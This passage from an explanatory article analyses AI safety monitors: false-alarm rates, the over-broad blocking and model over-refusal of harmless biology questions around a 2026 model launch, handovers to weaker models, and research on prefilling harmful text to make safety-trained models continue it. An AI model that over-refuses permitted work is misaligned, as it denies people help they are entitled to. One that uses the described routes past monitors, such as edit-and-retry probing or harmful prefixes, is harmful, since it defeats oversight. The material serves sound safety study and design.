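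Whether 53 wrong stops per catch is worthwhile depends on H and C, and for weapons instructions it probably is. But before lowering the threshold, the provider should compare the extra catches with the extra wrong stops, because the average can hide a poor tradeoff between them. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the catch rate from 95% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.2%. The average would rise to about 206 wrong stops per catch, which might still seem tolerable. In five million exchanges, though, the lower threshold would catch one extra harmful exchange and wrongly stop 7,500 extra harmless ones.

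The figure of ten in a million is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true rate of harmful exchanges in real traffic, because a provider can't count the ones it misses.

### From exchanges to people

A user cares less about the rate per exchange than about whether the monitor will spoil an afternoon's work. If each of 40 exchanges in a session has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

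1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰ ≈ 2%

For an agent that takes 300 monitored steps, the same calculation gives 14%. A false alarm can also be worse for an agent's user than for someone chatting, because it may halt a long task that nobody is watching.

In practice the errors are strongly correlated. A monitor that misclassifies one question about vaccines will probably misclassify the next, and the earlier question is still in the conversation it is checking. Suppose a million exchanges are divided into 25,000 sessions of 40 exchanges each. If 500 false alarms fell at random, they would affect about 495 sessions, nearly all of them only once. If they came in batches of 20, they would affect only 25 sessions, but the monitor would interrupt half the exchanges in each. The overall false alarm rate is 0.05% in both cases, but in the second the product is unusable for a few people.

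The clearest evidence of clustering comes from a small test of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 with unusually broad classifiers. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 and to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them all.

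| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The overall rate was 36%, but it varied widely by subject. A philosophy student would have noticed no interruptions. The monitor would have stopped a biology student who asked why natural selection favours tall giraffes. With 15 questions per subject, the differences between neighbouring rows may be chance, so the test doesn't establish that the monitor was more likely to flag school biology than virology. The gap between biology and philosophy is far too large to be due to chance.

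The same pattern is milder in narrower monitors. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers, which screened for help with chemical weapons, added more false alarms on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

False alarms that cluster on one user can also lead to penalties. OpenAI may review an account that repeatedly crosses its risk thresholds, restrict it or, in more serious cases, ban it. OpenAI concedes that this is a "coarse tool" that may catch valuable defensive work. A toxin researcher will set off a monitor more often than most criminals do. Providers should therefore track false alarms overall, by subject and by account, and count how many users get them repeatedly.

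### What the published rates count

Anthropic has published more false alarm figures than other providers, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| System | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, built for red-teaming | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved 2025 version, for several kinds of weapon | 1.74% | False alarms on Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved 2025 version, for chemical weapons only | 0.38% | Increase in refusals across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
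| Older two-classifier design, measured again in 2026 | 0.073% | Queries refused |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | Queries refused |
| Small classifier, then large | 0.036% | Queries refused |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.050% | Queries flagged in a shadow deployment |

The 0.38% figure is an increase over the model's refusals without classifiers. It amounts to about 19 conversations in 5,000, so a different sample could easily have produced a noticeably different rate. The 2026 figures from Cunningham and colleagues include every query the monitor refused, even those it refused correctly, but this makes little practical difference. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, excluding the correct refusals would lower the 0.050% rate only to about 0.049%.

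Cunningham and colleagues describe 0.05% as substantially lower than 0.38%. Part of the improvement may come from counting refusals per exchange instead of per conversation. If a conversation has five exchanges and each has a 0.073% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 0.36%, almost the same as the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The systems also differed in what they were meant to block. Comparing the 2026 figures with each other is more reliable. Among those, the newest design does better than the old one but slightly worse than the two in between.

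The refusal rate on a test set is also a poor guide to the rate on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On real traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, about half as much.

A shadow deployment avoids this problem because the monitor scores real traffic without stopping anything. The provider can then calculate from the scores how many exchanges any given threshold would have stopped. If its privacy rules allow, it can also have people read a sample of the flagged exchanges to see how many were harmless.

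The sample of queries has to be large. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 5,000 queries produce two or three flags, too few to compare thresholds. A sample of 100,000 produces about 50, though chance alone could easily make that 36 or 64. Anthropic ran its shadow deployment in December, when many students and researchers are on holiday, so the flag rate for biology questions might be higher in term time.

A shadow deployment blocks nothing, so however long it runs, it can't show how many users would give up after a wrong stop, how many would rephrase, or how attackers would change their methods. Harmful exchanges that the monitor scores as safe also go undetected, so a low flag rate may mean that the monitor is accurate or that it misses a lot.

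### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is up to 100 times the rate in the shadow deployment, but it is a share of sessions, not queries, and Fable 5's classifiers covered many more subjects. The figure includes correct triggers, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower, though Anthropic didn't say by how much.

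Complaints began almost immediately. Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, published by the technology news site The Register. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier fired on the first turn of nearly every session on his account in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session he had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported that the classifier flagged the word "cancer". Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security.

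Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that one of its writers asked "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal reply.

These stories can't establish a rate of false alarms, because people don't report the greetings that work. With the 18 to 30 million users that Claburn mentions, a false alarm for 1% of them would affect at least 180,000 people, so even a low rate could produce many complaints. But the stories help separate two kinds of mistake. Anthropic later said that it had deliberately launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so the monitor was working as intended when it stopped the question about proteins, but malfunctioning when it stopped "hello!". The greeting alone can't have been the cause, or every user would have had the same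 trouble, so something else about Famulare's account or setup probably triggered the block.

Critics objected to the intended blocks as well as the accidental ones. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who called it "deeply wrong" to use filters so sensitive that they often blocked medical questions. Silicon Canals pointed out that Anthropic was marketing the model for scientific research while its safeguards kept it from explaining what a prion is. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The company soon conceded to The Register that it had made the safeguards too strict.

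### The case for starting broad

Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the reasoning. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find anywhere else, so H was very large.

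It was also hard to estimate p, because harmful and useful research can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A capable attacker can present a dangerous task as this kind of research. Anthropic judged that a precise classifier would take weeks or months to build, and that the company could either delay the model for everyone or release it with most biology requests blocked.

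The handover strengthens this argument. A user whose biology question went to Opus 4.8 got an answer from what had been the best generally available Claude model the day before. The user lost only the difference in quality between two good answers, which must have been tiny for "What is protein?" Compared with delaying the new model's release, biologists lost little while everyone else got a better model.

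But false alarms did much more harm to some users. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned on the handover. Biologists doing difficult research couldn't use the stronger model, though they would have benefited most from it. The monitor therefore blocked medical benefits that Anthropic had advertised.

Starting broad seems right for a model that really could help build a biological weapon, but the critics have a stronger case about how it was done. A shadow deployment on a sample of traffic should have revealed that the monitor was stopping greetings, and Anthropic could have published how often it fired on ordinary health questions.

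Anthropic had a reason to distrust narrow safeguards. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), people can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust, and making them robust takes time. Anthropic had hidden its limits on help with building AI models partly because hidden limits could be narrower and raise very few false alarms. It dropped the secrecy within days and apologised.

### What the benchmarks measured

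The false alarms also made it hard to tell how good Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how independent testers reported scores for a product that sometimes answered with a different model. The testers had to decide whether to score Fable 5 alone or the mixture of models that customers received.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both with a fallback model and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the monitor blocked. When each refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The monitor must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, since a refusal lowers the score only if Opus would have answered correctly. The same change in scoring lowered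 the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a customer who looked only at the index would have concluded that the refusals hardly mattered.

Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, found that Opus took over about 8% of the tasks in the firm's main index, most of them science questions. The firm included Opus's answers in the results, and the combined system ranked first.

Interruptions caused more trouble on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the switch to Opus could come in the middle of one. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those Opus took over. Overall, it was 22.0%, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The two groups of tasks may not have been equally hard, so the five-point gap between them isn't a clean measure of how much the handovers hurt performance.

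Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs could mistake Opus's work for Fable 5's. Testers should publish one score that leaves out the blocked questions, to measure what the model can do, and another that counts the handovers, to measure what customers get. They should date both scores because the provider can retune the monitor at any time without changing the model.

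### The correction in August

On August 7, two months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten its constitution, the list of what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology handovers fell by about 85% across its products.

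The new classifier therefore hands over about 150 biology requests for every 1,000 the old one would have. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and doctors can use it for more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

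The company explains the change with a diagram that runs from clearly harmless requests to clearly harmful ones. "Dual-use" requests, which could serve either purpose, are in the middle. Next to them is a safety margin of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. At launch, the blocking boundary was well into the harmless side, and the update moved it closer to the dual-use requests.

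A provider can move a boundary like this by raising the threshold, but that would also let more harmful requests through. Retraining can do better, because a classifier trained to distinguish lab results from lab protocols can pass more results without passing more protocols. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content. It gave no catch rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better classification rather than from accepting more risk.

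A provider has to find false alarms before it can correct them. Anthropic said it kept Fable 5's conversations for 30 days partly to find and reduce false positives. A provider that stores no conversations has to rely on complaints, which come mostly from people who know that a monitor stopped them and have the patience to report it.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, but chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking. This follows from the threshold rule, since a more capable model raises H, which lowers the chance of harm at which a stop is worthwhile. Even so, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. False alarms may have fallen partly because Anthropic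 now lets everyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The system card's summary gives no figures for these comparisons.

### OpenAI's stricter monitor

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2026. It reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It also warned that the new safeguards could interfere with harmless users, and added an option to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

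The word "potentially" matters because, if the number of real attackers stayed about the same, a tenfold rise in blocks could mean that the old monitor missed most of them, that the new one stops many more innocent people, or both. In the worked example, the old monitor already caught 95% of harmful exchanges, so a monitor that blocked ten times as much would add at most 0.5 correct blocks and more than 4,500 false alarms per million exchanges. OpenAI's earlier monitors may have been much weaker than that, but a tenfold rise in blocks isn't enough evidence that protection rose by the same amount.

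The model also refuses some harmless requests by itself, so a monitor's false alarms account for only some of the wrongful refusals users see. OpenAI tested its models without the monitor on harmless questions about advanced biology. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30% of them, GPT-5.5 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1%. On the most dangerous biology prompts, the share of safe responses fell from 96% for GPT-5.4 to 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

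A provider with a good monitor can reasonably accept that trade, because the monitor may catch what the model lets through. Users gain only if the monitor doesn't stop the same harmless questions. The provider should measure refusals by the model and the monitor together, as Sharma and colleagues did when they reported the increase in refusals over an unguarded model.

### Letting verified professionals through

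A single threshold for everyone works badly when some people are much more likely than others to misuse the answer to the same request. Suppose one in 100 members of the public who ask for a working software exploit would use it for a crime, but only one in 10,000 vetted security testers would. If H is 1,000 times C, a stop is worthwhile when p exceeds about one in 1,000, so the monitor should block the request from the public and allow it from the testers.

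A wrong stop also does more harm to a professional. If it does ten times as much harm to a tester as to a curious amateur, the monitor should allow about ten times the risk before it stops the tester. Both effects are reasons for more permissive settings for people whose identity and work the provider has checked.

OpenAI runs two programmes of this kind. Trusted Access for Cyber is open to organisations and to individuals who verify their identity, and allows work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Members must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, because anyone who takes over a verified account also gets its permissions. Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to organisations, and OpenAI reviews both the institution and its intended use. Neither programme removes the monitor or permits the most dangerous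 kinds of help.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models, including its strongest, with looser biology safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, the company's Cyber Verification Program covered Opus 5 and was due to add Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. Members of the biology program don't automatically get looser cybersecurity safeguards, which is sensible because evidence that someone is a biologist is irrelevant to whether they should get help with hacking.

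Programmes like these help people who can document what they do, such as university or drug company staff. They are less help to an independent researcher, a graduate student at a poor institution or anyone in a country the provider considers too risky. Verification is also weakest against the attackers who worry Anthropic most, because a state weapons programme can employ real scientists at a real laboratory. The one-in-10,000 figure might therefore be far too optimistic for biology, where the harm from one failure could outweigh every other consideration.

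Verification also can't make up for a monitor that blocks too much. Nobody should have to prove their profession to ask about natural selection, and most people with a question about a blood test have no credentials to show. The August update helped those users, but professional researchers still needed verified access.

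## Deciding what happens when the monitor fires

When the monitor fires, the provider can end the answer, pause the conversation so the user can edit it, hand the request to another model, or send the case to a person. Most stops interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, and the provider's choice largely determines how much harm these false alarms do.

### Matching the response to the danger

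A provider should end the answer, rather than hand the request to a weaker model, when the text would be dangerous whichever model wrote it. If the weaker model could also explain how to make a nerve agent, the handover wouldn't prevent the harm. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can also end abusive conversations themselves, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic introduces a safety feature allowing Claude AI to terminate harmful conversations* reports, but that decision doesn't come from a monitor.

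Handing a conversation to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from an ability that model lacks, so the right substitute depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5 and 5.1 pass biology requests to Opus 5 but offensive hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 can't take the hacking requests because it has to hand over some of its own hacking requests. But in biology, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes it as less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to new discoveries, so it answers under much the same safeguards as Opus 4.8. The substitute need not be weaker in every case. OpenAI (2025) described sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models.

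Pausing works best when the user can remove whatever set off the monitor. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warned that encoded text and git commit hashes (strings of letters and digits that label versions of a program) could trigger a filter meant for weapons, because they resemble attempts to disguise a request. A programmer can easily delete a commit hash. Attackers can also edit and retry, which is how best-of-N jailbreaking works, so a provider that lets users do this should count how often each account does it.

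If the provider sends the case to a person, it has to choose the right one. When OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents pauses GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may ask a user of ChatGPT or Codex, its programming tool, to review the action before the agent continues. The user is a good judge of whether the agent has misbehaved because they know what they wanted it to do, such as whether to delete certain files. User review doesn't work when the user is the one misusing the agent, because someone trying to build malware would approve the next step.

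The task just stops if the agent runs through OpenAI's API, the interface that developers' own programs use. Developers can build their own review step. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises them to compare each sensitive action with what the customer has authorised, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and block them if no reviewer is available.

The provider's staff are too slow and expensive to review every stop. At roughly 500 stops per million exchanges and five minutes per review, they would need about 42 hours for every million exchanges. Their time is better spent on decisions about accounts. For example, OpenAI lets developers attach a "safety identifier" to each user, so that after warnings and human review, OpenAI can suspend that user instead of the developer's whole organisation.

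Imposing such penalties requires more care than stopping an answer. Developers can contact support if they need access back before a seven-day cybersecurity suspension ends. But OpenAI says in its documentation of safety checks for GPT-5 that it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. The same page describes a much milder first response, which is to delay the stream while further checks run.

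### One request, stopped halfway

In a hypothetical case, a small company has built a coding assistant on Claude Fable 5. A programmer asks it why a file server crashes when it receives an oversized message, and asks for a short program that reproduces the crash. The model explains the bug and starts writing the program. After 300 tokens, the monitor flags the program as a possible attack.

The fragments of text stop, and the company's software receives a closing event with the "stop reason" set to "refusal" rather than the usual value, which shows that the model reached the end of its answer. With it come the category "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists four other categories, which cover biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic tells developers to check the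 stop reason rather than the category, because the category can be empty and software that looks only for a named one will miss some refusals.

Developers can't rely on the HTTP status code to detect refusals. Web servers begin each reply with this code, where 200 means the request succeeded and 400 or above means an error. A refused request still gets a 200. This is hard to avoid when the answer is streamed, because the server sends the code before the text, when the monitor may not have fired yet. But Anthropic also returns 200 for refusals that aren't streamed, and it lists refused requests in a batch as "succeeded". If the monitor started refusing a tenth of a developer's requests, a dashboard that tracked only errors would show nothing unusual.

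For organisations with zero data retention, OpenAI can instead return an error labelled `cyber_policy`, which may arrive partway through a streamed answer. Ordinary error monitoring is more likely to detect this kind of block. But many programs automatically resend failed requests, which could send the same suspicious request several times and bring the account closer to suspension.

Anthropic tells developers to discard the 300 tokens of unfinished answer. Running an incomplete program can do damage. For example, code that replaces a settings file might delete the old version and break off before the lines that write the new one. An explanation can also break off before its most important warning. The company can display text as it arrives, but its software shouldn't run code, save files or send messages until it has received the stop reason.

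### Why the next message fails too

The programmer now types, "Never mind, just fix the bug." That message isn't suspicious, but the monitor also rereads the earlier request for a program that crashes the server, so it will probably fire again.

The company's software therefore has to reset the context first. Anthropic's sample code does this by clearing the whole history. That is the simplest solution, but the programmer could lose an afternoon of accumulated explanations. Removing only the latest exchange preserves more, but it relies on a guess that the latest exchange was the cause, because the category gives only the subject of the problem and not the passage.

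Guessing what triggered a block can be difficult because the monitor checks everything the model reads. In Claude's apps, Anthropic includes stored memories, files, web search results and material from connected services. A security bulletin may therefore trigger a block when someone asks for a summary of it, and rewording the question won't help while the bulletin is still attached. Checking outside material might also let a web page's author interrupt other people's agents by planting text that looks dangerous.

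An application should probably remove the newest exchange or document first and tell the user what it removed. If the next attempt also fails, starting a new conversation with a short, harmless summary of the work is better than deleting one message after another. Each further attempt may cost money, and repeated attempts look a lot like probing of the monitor to the provider.

### What the second model receives

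The company could also have arranged a handover to another model in advance. Anthropic turns this on by default in its own apps, but API developers have to ask for it. They can let Anthropic choose the substitute for each category or name up to three models to try in order. They can also retry from their own software, which is the only option for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

If the answer is streaming and Anthropic's servers make the retry, Opus 4.8 receives the conversation and the 300 tokens of text, and continues from where Fable 5 stopped. It doesn't receive Fable's private reasoning or its unfinished requests to outside tools. The software gets a marker where Opus takes over, and everything it received before that remains valid, so the instruction to discard partial text applies only if no other model takes over.

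If the answer isn't streaming, the reply omits the 300 tokens, and Opus starts again without seeing them. This is slower but seems safer, because in the streamed version Opus has to continue a program that the monitor flagged as dangerous, and a model may treat a half-written answer differently from a new question. The advantage of the streamed version is that the programmer doesn't see an explanation disappear and return in different words.

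A stream begins with the name of the model that is answering, in this case Fable 5. If the software saves that name and ignores the marker, its records will list Fable as the author of the part that Opus wrote. When the monitor fires before any text appears, the stream begins with Opus's name instead, but the programmer also has to wait through the failed attempt.

After a handover, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over and sends later turns of that conversation straight to it. Otherwise the developer might pay on every turn for another attempt that would fail. Anthropic stores a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the conversation so far, instead of the conversation itself. Editing an earlier message should change the hash, so that the conversation goes to Fable again. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the developer's software must be able to handle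 another attempt with Fable at any time. In the apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

This routing makes a false alarm much more disruptive in a long task. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm. If only the flagged steps went to the weaker model, it would handle 0.05% of the work on average. If the first false alarm also sent it all the remaining steps, it would handle about 7%. This comparison slightly overstates the drawback of Anthropic's routing, because the flagged text stays in the history and would probably trigger more blocks anyway. Still, the difference is a good reason to start each independent part of a long task in a fresh conversation.

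### Who pays for a stopped answer

Anthropic's charges depend on when the monitor fires and why:

| Category | Before any text | After text has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, other harms or no named category | No charge | Prompt and text so far |
| Biology, building competing AI models or extracting reasoning | Prompt | Prompt and text so far |

If another model takes over, the developer pays for its work too. Suppose Fable costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, and Opus costs half as much. The programmer's conversation is 20,000 tokens long, and the full answer would have been 1,000. Fable's answer would cost 25 cents without an interruption. If Fable writes 300 tokens and Opus writes the other 700, Fable's part costs 21.5 cents and Opus's about 12, counting the prompt each time. The total is roughly 33 cents, a third more than Fable alone would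 cost, even though the weaker model wrote most of the answer.

Switching a conversation to another model after the monitor fires can add to its cost. Providers cache a model's calculations for the earlier part of a conversation because reading them back costs less than repeating them, but another model can't use that cache and has to build its own. If reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price and storing it costs 1.25 times that price, a 100,000-token conversation on Opus costs 5 cents to read and 62.5 cents to store. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that covers the difference. Developers who write their own retry must claim the credit within five minutes and leave the conversation unchanged, so they lose it if the user edits the message first.

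The credit doesn't cover the stopped attempt. Charging for text the model has already produced is fairly easy to defend, since the provider did the work and the user may have read it. Charging for biology requests that produced no text is more controversial. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that, as of September 2026, it charges only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives.

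The obvious objection is that innocent users then pay for the monitor's mistakes. When real attacks are rare, many of the users it flags can be innocent even if its false alarm rate is low. A chemist who asks for help designing a drug may also be asking for something Anthropic has decided to block. Anthropic may not count that as a false positive, but the chemist has done nothing wrong and is still charged. Anthropic acknowledges in its description of the biology category that beneficial research can trigger it, and wrote in August that some false positives would "inevitably" remain.

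The charge is also a serious obstacle only to attackers who try hundreds of thousands of prompts. At $10 per million tokens, 300 attempts at a 400-token jailbreak cost $1.20. A scientist who has loaded 200,000 tokens of papers into a conversation could pay $2 for one false alarm, though caching might reduce that considerably. Refused requests also count towards the account's rate limit, the number of requests it may send in a given time, and this slows attackers down without charging anyone.

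Anthropic could waive the charge for an account's first few early blocks each month and still keep most of the deterrent. Attackers could spread their attempts over many accounts, but creating and maintaining those accounts would give Anthropic another chance to catch them.

### Asking before switching

In 2025, Anthropic let users decide whether to switch models when a filter stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could continue the conversation with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less of a risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could also edit the message or report a mistake. In 2026, Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model automatically by default. If the user turns this off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model.

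OpenAI's approach to GPT-5.6 was closer to Anthropic's older one. While an extra safety check delayed a request to one of the larger models, OpenAI might offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, the family's fastest and least capable model. It promised that this control would not switch models silently. Users could wait for the larger model's better answer, though those who chose Luna might do so just before that answer passed the check. When Anthropic's automatic switch happens, the monitor has already blocked the request.

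A later help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the retry. OpenAI instead advises users whose content it won't show to narrow the request, explain the defensive or preventive purpose, and contact support if a harmless request keeps failing. This advice is less useful than the retry to someone who would accept a weaker model's answer.

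Asking the user before switching models is better when someone is present and the quality of the answer matters. An engineer may prefer to reword a question rather than accept a weaker analysis of a bridge, while a novelist may not care which model suggests a character's name. An automatic switch is more useful for an unattended agent, which would otherwise sit idle until someone responded.

### When the handover goes wrong

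The weaker model, Opus 4.8, has its own training and safety systems, so it may also refuse a request that looks dangerous enough. An app user then has to edit the message. If a developer has named several models and they all decline, the developer gets the last one's refusal, after extra waiting and perhaps extra charges.

The weaker model may also be overloaded. The API then returns the original refusal without attempting the handover, and names a model to try directly. Suppose a company sends Fable 1,000 requests a minute, expects ten handovers, and reserves enough capacity on Opus for 20. If a change to the monitor raises the number needed to 50, 30 users a minute will get refusals even though the company set up a handover for them. Anthropic advises developers to set the substitute's limits according to the number of refusals they expect, but developers should leave a good margin, since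 the provider can retune the monitor without warning.

Some requests may have no handover. An agent often splits a task among several subagents, each of which calls a model separately. The main agent's handover setting doesn't carry over to calls made inside its tools, so a subagent can fail even when the main agent is protected. Code that resends requests after an error may also lack the setting, and Anthropic notes that those requests are among the most likely to need it.

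A retry can repeat work if the first model has already used tools. When a refusal arrives after a tool on Anthropic's servers has run, the credit is valid only if the new model continues the partial answer, because starting over would run the tool again and charge for it twice. Developers need similar protection for their own tools, especially those that make payments, since a repeated payment could do much more damage than the few cents wasted on a repeated web search.

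A failure is hardest to notice when the user still gets an answer, but a worse one. In February 2026, a Codex subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that the tool had suddenly become slower and felt very different that afternoon. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that classifiers reroute the entire request to the less capable model when they detect signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a plan to add notices about the rerouting.

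That user knew the tool well enough to notice the difference, but the owner of a program that summarises contracts overnight may learn of the switch only when a customer finds a missing clause. Anthropic recommends logging every refusal and every answer from a substitute model, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge. This catches requests that no model answered but not poor answers, because a bad summary from Opus still counts as a successful handover.

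To catch those problems, a developer has to test the substitute on the product's real tasks before relying on it, and track each model's quality separately. If the substitute does badly on an important task, the software should pause and ask someone what to do.

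## How models behave after they have been cut off

After a stop, the software no longer requests tokens from the model, and the model keeps no memory of the exchange outside the transcript. Whether the same model or a different one writes the next turn, the only trace of the stop is in the text it receives. A stop can otherwise affect a model only if the provider later trains it on transcripts that contain stops.

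If a monitor pauses an answer and then lets it resume, the model continues from the same prompt and partial answer whether the check took a second or an hour, so the pause leaves no trace. After a stop, the model's behavior depends largely on what the application leaves in the conversation history. If the application has cleared the blocked exchange, the model responds as if the exchange had never happened. If the application leaves half a program there without explanation and the user types "go on", the model will most likely write the rest of the program.

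### Why a model carries on from partial text

Language models learn from documents in which the second half nearly always continues the first, so a model that has written half a recipe tends to finish it. Safety training should override this tendency when the recipe is for a bomb, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer.

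Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much those words mattered, researchers made the version of the model without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its share of harmful answers to the same requests fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

The same thing happens in reverse. When the researchers started the safety-trained model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

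If h is a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can stop a model from producing harmful answers by teaching it never to begin one, even if it would always continue one that had been started. The model then looks perfectly safe until something else supplies the first token of a harmful answer. Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop partway, because people who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. Training that scores the model's own answers rarely teaches this either, because the model soon learns to refuse from the first word and then almost never produces a harmful opening that it could practise abandoning.

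Qi and colleagues trained a model on 256 examples in which a refusal followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model then continued harmful openings only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time and became only slightly less helpful on ordinary requests.

Later work suggests that such training mostly moves the weakness deeper into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on answers that opened with harmful text, up to thousands of tokens long. After 500 tokens, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with the deeper training refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test, while the unmodified model almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

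*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between tokens 20 and 100, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. But the measurements stopped at token 128, so they don't show whether the effect lasts through a long answer.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found a way to make models refuse partway through a harmful answer. Chat software puts a marker at the start of each of the model's turns, and models have learned to refuse just after that marker. Every 100 tokens, the researchers copied the unfinished answer, added the marker to the copy and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contained a refusal, the software ended the answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

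A user's next message also leads to a new turn, so a model should be more likely to refuse there than if the software asks it to continue the old answer from where it stopped. The researchers didn't test this with a user's message in between, and a user who insists might weaken the effect. Still, the effect is a good reason to be wary of a handover in which the second model continues the flagged text directly.

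### Training a model to take back a bad start

A model can also learn to abandon an answer that has started badly. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when this happens. The software then shows the user only the text after the token, but the earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes its second attempt.

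The researchers started with pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. They cut each unsafe answer short at a point where a safety classifier already judged it unsafe, then trained the model to follow the fragment with the reset token and the safe answer. They did not train it to produce the fragment itself, because that would have made unsafe openings more likely.

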